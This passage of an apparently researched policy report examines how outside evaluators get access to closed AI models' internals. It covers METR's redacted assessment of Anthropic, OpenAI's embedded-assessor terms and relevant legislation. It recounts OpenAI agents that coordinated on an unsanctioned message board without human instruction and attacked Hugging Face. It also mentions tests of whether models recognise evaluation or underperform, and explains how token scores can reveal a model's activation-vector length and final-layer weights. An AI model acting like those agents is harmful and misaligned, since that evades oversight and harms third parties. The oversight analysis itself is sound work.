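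The strongest argument that the agreement widens access is that few outsiders had anything like it before. As recently as January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire's staff will now be able to examine the internals of OpenAI's models, and they have experience with very large models from their work on Kimi K2 Thinking. They may notice problems that OpenAI's own team would miss. If the arrangement works, other developers will also find it harder to argue that letting outsiders study a model's internals necessarily puts its weights at risk.

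Goodfire can be both a contractor and the first outside group to study these models' internals on a significant scale. How much everyone else learns depends on what it publishes. Publishing only a few striking examples would leave readers with the same problem as a developer's system card. It would be much more useful if Goodfire reported how often its methods failed, tested its labels on near misses and explained who chose the training runs it studied.

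Outside researchers probably won't get a dictionary for a closed OpenAI model from Goodfire. The company kept its dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking private even though that model's weights are open, and to release one for a closed OpenAI model it would also need OpenAI's permission.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first large test of such terms. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and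 the use of AI. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't be surprising.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

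METR had negotiated permission to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

They still can't judge the evidence for themselves. This matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. For example, METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. Another expert might estimate 50% from the same material, but only METR and Anthropic can see it.

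### Narrow categories and broad redactions

In October, Anthropic said it would require redactions only in narrow categories. That seems hard to reconcile with the removal of most of the best evidence three weeks later.

Timing may explain part of the difference. METR began its assessment in August, before Amodei's pledge and the October announcement, and Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" may date from then. If so, later assessments should give Anthropic a narrower right to redact.

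But narrow categories could produce the same result, because a few kinds of information can make up most of the evidence on a particular question. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, but an assessor needs that kind of information to know how quickly a company is improving its models. Before the assessment came out, a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

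Model architecture could be a similar problem for interpretability. Anthropic gives compute and training as examples and doesn't mention architecture, but it keeps the architecture of its recent models secret, so assessors should probably expect it to treat architectural details as confidential. Interpretability results contain many such details. If an assessor found that a latent for "this is a test" was active in 30% of transcripts, a full account would give the size of the dictionary and three details of the model's architecture: the layer, the total number of layers and the length of the activation vectors.

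If the developer redacted those details, readers would still have the 30% figure and could judge whether the assessor tested the label properly. They would know less about what the dictionary might have missed, for example because it covered only one layer out of a hundred. A developer could reduce this loss by letting the assessor give approximate details, such as "about two-thirds of the way through the model", as Anthropic did for its SAE on Mythos Preview.

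### METR's other reviews

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite Anthropic's redaction rights. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment, and Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report for the review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but it thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, and METR says it describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

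Earlier reviews involved less conflict over redactions. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, then supplied further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR concluded that, on balance, the publicly stated reasons justified the redactions. Those redactions were to Anthropic's own report, whereas in November 2026 Anthropic removed material from METR's report.

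OpenAI's changes to METR's work that month were even smaller. METR had reviewed how the company tested its gpt-oss models for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) says OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. This was the only material edit, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control over it. This arrangement is probably the closest Google and Meta have come to the newer agreements. Like those agreements, it gave METR the models' written reasoning, with no mention of activations.

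These cases suggest that the subject of an assessment affects redactions at least as much as the contract does. Anthropic could let METR explain why a model was unlikely to sabotage anything without revealing to competitors how to build a better one. Avoiding such disclosures was much harder in an assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Interpretability probably falls in between, since a finding about deception may be harmless to publish even when the method behind it reveals how the developer builds or trains its models.

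### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation had much tighter terms than the later agreements. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Goyal and colleagues recount that the three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions they had agreed on with the company in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Nobody else from outside the company investigated.

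The outside researchers still found a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, compares their report with OpenAI's own, which he thought mostly confirmed what people already knew. The outside report described around 1,200 agents that found an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although each had its own task. Agents often said they wanted to help their peers, and they organised themselves without any human telling them to.

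The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The three researchers had six days, so each would have had to read almost 3,900 items a day to cover everything between them. They had to choose what to examine closely, and a longer investigation might have found more.

They could read what the agents had written about their motives, but they couldn't test those motives by experiment. One such experiment would put the same model back in the same situation without the other agents' messages and check whether it still joined the attack. Researchers with access to the model's activations could also look for concepts that the agents didn't mention. Both required access to the model, which OpenAI's own researchers also lacked.

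The investigation shows that outsiders can learn a lot from detailed written records. They may learn less about future incidents if models write down less of their reasoning. A month earlier, on 28 July, METR had outlined the access that a thorough outside investigation might require, but it got six days for this one.

### OpenAI's promise of employee-level access

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Details of the Hugging Face attack had by then alarmed many people in the field. Many safety researchers think the November programme falls well short of his promise.

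Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She considers these conversations important because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked. None of the groups could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has chosen credible partners whose investigations will be valuable, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

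In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for access equivalent to an employee's. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such tests couldn't have caught it. Seven weeks after the paper came out, Apollo accepted more limited access in an agreement with OpenAI. Apollo will see unreleased models and training checkpoints, which addresses much of its complaint about timing, but OpenAI controls which employees it can speak to freely.

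Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If someone else contacts the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. There are also rules about what they can publish from the conversations they do have. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety test didn't run on one version of a model. Apollo could publish this in either of two situations:

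- It finds independent proof, for example in the test records.
- OpenAI formally confirms that the statement is true, which the agreement calls an attestation.

If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim and Apollo can't find proof of it, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to give an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but an employee who knows about a problem that left no record may not be able to make it public through Apollo.

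OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It said it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen the ones that matter most for checking important safety claims.

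Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI also worried that embedded staff might take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the companies had discussed having employees watch the assessors as they worked, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second measure would require METR, which now has agreements with both companies, to use separate teams.

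According to the same report, both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Those principles allow redactions if the developer can remove only confidential details and can't change the conclusions. The assessors' independence then depends on how much of the evidence counts as confidential.

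Relations between staff and assessors may matter as much as the formal terms. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute OpenAI's account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that employees no longer know which kinds of contact with outside experts are acceptable. If they are right, some employees may avoid embedded assessors even when the rules allow contact.

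Korbak later said that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He said Altman had overpromised and that OpenAI wanted to retract the promise quietly.

### Who chooses the assessors?

Anthropic's agreement with METR sounds more generous but has also been criticised. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors, if applied to METR, would probably require it to step aside.

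Money seems to be less of a problem. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive, but it does need access. METR says on its home page that AI companies have also given it tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. An assessor that embarrassed a developer might lose both the access and the tokens, and it couldn't get access to a closed model from anyone else. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that this risk hasn't silenced it.

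Each member of Transluce's embedded team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Someone outside OpenAI's management will therefore be able to compare the two versions, but the public and competing researchers won't.

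Even a very good embedded assessment is difficult for anyone else to repeat. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger group of more independent auditors who see less. The 2026 agreements gave almost all the new access to embedded evaluators. A university researcher who doubts one of Goodfire's findings about an OpenAI model will still have to ask Goodfire or OpenAI to check it.

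## Why do developers withhold model internals, and do any rules make them share?

Developers have several reasons to refuse a university researcher access to the inside of a closed model. How much each one matters depends on what the researcher wants to see, since a list of labels reveals far less than a copy of the weights. The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of sharing puts at risk.

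| Reason for withholding | Weights | Activations | Dictionary | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | The whole model | Some of the weights, if someone collects enough data | Very little from an SAE, more from a transcoder | Nothing |
| Trade secrets | The whole architecture | Length of the vectors, possibly the number of layers | Length of the vectors, the layer covered | Hints about the training data |
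| Copying by rivals | A finished copy | A richer training signal than text | Little | Little |
| Users' privacy | Memorised training text | The text the model was reading | Example passages, if they come from users | Little |
| Misuse | Removal of the safeguards | High if outsiders can change them, low if they can only read them | Low, unless outsiders can change activations | Very low |
| Staff time | Low | High | Moderate | Low |

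### Theft of the weights

A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. This is a good reason to keep the weights of a dangerous model private, and none of the access proposals below involves publishing them.

Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes a model easier to reverse-engineer, citing research on recovering embedding layers and even weights. They add that log-probabilities alone can reveal details of the architecture.

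The last step of a language model shows how this works. The model multiplies its final activation vector h by a matrix W, which gives a score for every possible next token:

s = Wh

Suppose the activation vector h contains two numbers, a and b, and the model has only three tokens, with scores of a, b and a + b. Someone who sees enough sets of scores will notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two, and can conclude that h contains two numbers. In a model with 100,000 tokens and activation vectors of 5,120 numbers, the scores can vary in only 5,120 independent ways. About 6,000 complete sets of scores would be enough to discover the length of the vectors.

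The same scores also reveal h, up to an unknown change of coordinates. An outsider could therefore train a dictionary on the final layer even if the developer shared no activations. Developers can make this much harder by returning only a few probabilities, or none.

If a developer shared h along with the scores, an outsider could solve for W exactly. In this example, W has 512 million weights, about 2% of a model with 27 billion. The other layers are harder to recover because they do more than a single multiplication.

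The amount of data is a more practical problem. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, lists limiting output rates as one way to stop weights from leaking. A trillion weights take up about 1 TB at one byte each. If a developer let only that much data leave its servers each year, it would take 33 years to send out the 33 TB of activations that Goodfire stored from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking.

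Outsiders could avoid this by training the dictionary on the developer's machines and taking away only the trained dictionary. Goodfire's dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, for example, is a 4.3 GB file. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) like this contains none of the model's weights. A transcoder is riskier to share because it imitates part of the model, but it leaves out the attention mechanism and can't generate text by itself.

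### Trade secrets and copying

Even a dictionary reveals some architectural details, such as the length of the activation vectors. Labels don't reveal those details, but they might hint at the training data, for example by showing that hundreds of latents respond to one kind of exam question.

Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They suggest safeguards such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and document rooms on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under similar terms.

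These safeguards work well for a few vetted people, but they don't help a researcher who wants to publish a dictionary for everyone. To allow that, the developer would have to let competitors learn a few architectural details. Those details are probably worth much less to a competitor than the training methods, which a dictionary doesn't contain.

Rivals can also copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Goyal and colleagues note that ordinary API access is enough for this, so every paying customer can already collect the outputs needed. Activations could make the copy better, because a rival could train its model to match the original's internal steps as well as its answers. But this would take a lot of data, and a developer can watch a handful of approved researchers much more closely than millions of customers.

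### Privacy, misuse and staff time

Companies also cite privacy. Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training data from models through an API alone. Activations also contain information about whatever the model is reading, and tools like Anthropic's NLAs can turn some of it back into words, so a developer that shares activations from a customer's conversation reveals part of that conversation.

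The simplest precaution is to run the model on public text, as outside researchers usually do with open models. A dictionary's directions contain no personal details, but its example passages might, so taking those passages from public text also makes the dictionary safe to share. But checking Anthropic's finding that Claude's internals show unspoken suspicion of a test in under 1% of real conversations requires real conversations, or at least a way to analyse them without seeing them.

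Misuse is mainly a concern when outsiders can change activations, because they could steer the model to suppress its refusals. Goodfire left some harmful latents out of its public service for this kind of reason. Outsiders who can only read activations get the same answers as any other user.

Some outside evaluators already have access to more dangerous versions of models. Developers that sign the EU code agree to give evaluators the version with the fewest safety measures. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to plan a cyberattack. A company that trusts evaluators with that version has little reason to fear that they will misuse read-only access to activations.

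Giving outsiders access takes staff time. Developers have to set up safeguards, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suggest that common standards and a dedicated contact person would reduce the work.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that one with white-box access could cost several million dollars a year. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, $5 million is 0.1%, so cost is a weak excuse for the largest developers to withhold access. They have more difficulty sparing the few engineers who understand the systems that record activations.

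These reasons are weak arguments against publishing labels. Anthropic already has labels for the latents it discusses in its system cards, and it could release many more after checking them for sensitive material. But although labels are the easiest thing to share, they are the least useful for checking the developer's claims, because outsiders can't test a label without the latent's activity on new text.

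### Structured access as a compromise

Many of these replies depend on structured access, which leaves the weights with the developer. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to work out the least access that different kinds of safety research need. They reviewed published studies and interviewed researchers, and found that some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get access to suitable models.

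Interpretability is one of the fields that need the most access to models, because researchers often have to read and change both weights and activations. Yet the "research API" that Bucknall and Trager proposed doesn't include activations among its core features. It would provide token scores, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, information about training, and families of related models. It would also keep old versions available, which is important for anyone using a feature dictionary, because a dictionary made for one version may not fit the next.

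Bucknall and Trager concluded that access to internals might become more important if interpretability methods became reliable. The researchers they interviewed agreed that mature methods would be valuable for safety tests but disagreed about how attainable such methods were.

Their full list of possible kinds of access also includes custom function insertion, which would let researchers run their own calculations on the model's activations, as NDIF already lets them do with open models.

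The two main proposals from January 2026 include white-box work, but neither makes it standard. Charnock and colleagues reserve it for their Access Level 3, which they suggest for models with a sudden jump in abilities, for release decisions that depend on the evaluation, or for cases where privacy tools make it safe. They think developers could already provide Level 2, which does not include access to activations.

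Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be in the result:

- **Level 1** lasts weeks or a few months and uses black-box access. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- **Level 2** lasts at least several months and uses grey-box access. Auditors use some of the model's internals to check, for example, whether it deliberately underperforms on tests.
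- **Level 3** lasts for years. Auditors have white-box access to all the company's models, carry out extensive interpretability research and receive their payment from someone other than the company.
- **Level 4** adds checks that could catch a company actively trying to deceive its auditors, such as unannounced inspections and tests of the computing hardware.

They recommended Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

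Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI already covers model internals, so in that respect it is ahead of these proposals. But it is much narrower than a Level 3 audit, which would cover the whole company and let auditors examine anything that concerned them.

### What the rules require

No rule clearly entitles an outside researcher to a closed model's activations. The EU code comes closest, because it at least names them.

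| Rule | Words on outsiders' access | Are activations named? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | "adequate access", with internals "as appropriate" | Yes | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California's SB 53 | No right of access | No | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | "systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" | Not in the access clauses | Bill in the US House of Representatives |

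A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU code agrees to give its evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Another clause extends this access to independent external evaluators. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

The words "as appropriate" leave much open to interpretation. Charnock and colleagues think that the code requires at least black-box access and that white-box access goes beyond the current state of the art, though they acknowledge that other readings are possible. Under the code, companies should also weigh the security risks of deeper access. They don't need an outside evaluator if the model is similar to one they have already found safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

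After a model's release, signatories have to give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and its chain of thought. This requirement doesn't cover activations, so outsiders are more likely to get them before release than after.

Companies must also tell the EU's AI Office what access they gave each evaluator, so the office can find out whether anyone is sharing activations, even if the public can't. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can comply with the EU's AI Act without following the code. The European Commission's powers to demand information and access to models were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

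California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to give any outsider access. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, though Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these narrowly. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face did not trigger a mandatory report.

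Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. The state's SB 315, signed in July, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From January 2028, these developers will have to pay for independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Auditors can check much of a company's compliance from documents and interviews, so they may not examine a model's activations.

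Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's record (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026) showed no further action by early September.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to have a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need an outside verification organisation, licensed by the government, to judge whether their precautions are adequate and report at least every six months.

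Both kinds of reviewer could see whatever is "reasonably necessary" for their work, so someone would have to decide whether that includes activations. A developer could argue that it doesn't, citing AuditBench and similar studies in which white-box tools often added little to what auditors learned from prompts. That argument would be weak if the developer's own safety case relied on activations, as Anthropic's system cards partly do.

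A verification organisation would have some leverage in such a dispute. It would have to report any material limit on its access, and a developer that broke the access rule could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill would also let the government order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring replication, although only a licensed organisation could do it.

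Some interpretability companies might not qualify as compliance auditors, because a developer couldn't hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. For example, Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so it couldn't hire Goodfire for this audit.

The bill's sponsors want national standards to avoid different rules in each state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Congress also overrode state laws, Illinois's audits might never begin.

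The White House has a separate framework for evaluating models. It reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but declined to publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*), so outsiders can't check whether it covers model internals.

### Who decides what reviewers can publish?

A reviewer with full access may still not be free to report what they find. Reuters' October account of negotiations over embedded assessors showed that developers may push for a lot of control over publication. Written rules can limit that control.

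The EU code limits how long a company can hold up publication by evaluators who test a model after its release. These evaluators have to follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, but the company normally can't delay or block their findings for more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would make the risk materially worse. Evaluators who receive commercially confidential information before release have to agree to protect it, and the time limit doesn't end that obligation.

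The FRONTIER Act would limit redactions more directly. A verification organisation would send its full report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then publish a version of the report, redacting only what is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security and a few other things. The developer would have to explain its redactions, and officials who thought one was too broad could ask for a review.

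In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, this would have let a government official read the evidence Anthropic removed and challenge the redactions. The public might still have seen no more than it did, because most of that evidence would probably have counted as trade secrets.

Developers might redact interpretability findings more than other evidence under this rule, because they could also redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company that monitors its model with probes could argue that details of the probes fall into this category. An outside researcher would need those details to judge whether the probes work.

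A reviewer can make redactions less harmful by telling readers how much the missing material matters. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR probably could not have said the same about its October assessment of Anthropic.

### Research without permission

Many researchers study closed models through ordinary accounts, without a special agreement with the company. If they break the terms of use, for example by testing how to get around the safeguards, the company can close their accounts or take legal action. A safe harbour is a rule that protects researchers from both if they act in good faith.

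Signatories to the EU code promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The promise covers evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria, so it appears to exclude anyone who never applied or was turned down.

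The FRONTIER Act's rules on audits and verification would protect only licensed verification organisations, mainly from lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed. Independent researchers would get no similar protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend a broader safe harbour for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would limit it to work that follows established practices, so that careless work would not escape liability.

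Such protection would help interpretability research least on closed models, where access is scarcest. Researchers who study open-weight models rarely need it, because the licence usually allows the work. With a closed model, it could protect a researcher who publishes a new jailbreak or works out the length of the activation vectors from token scores. But it wouldn't give researchers the activations themselves, which stay on the developer's servers, and a rule for good-faith research is very unlikely to excuse breaking in to get them.
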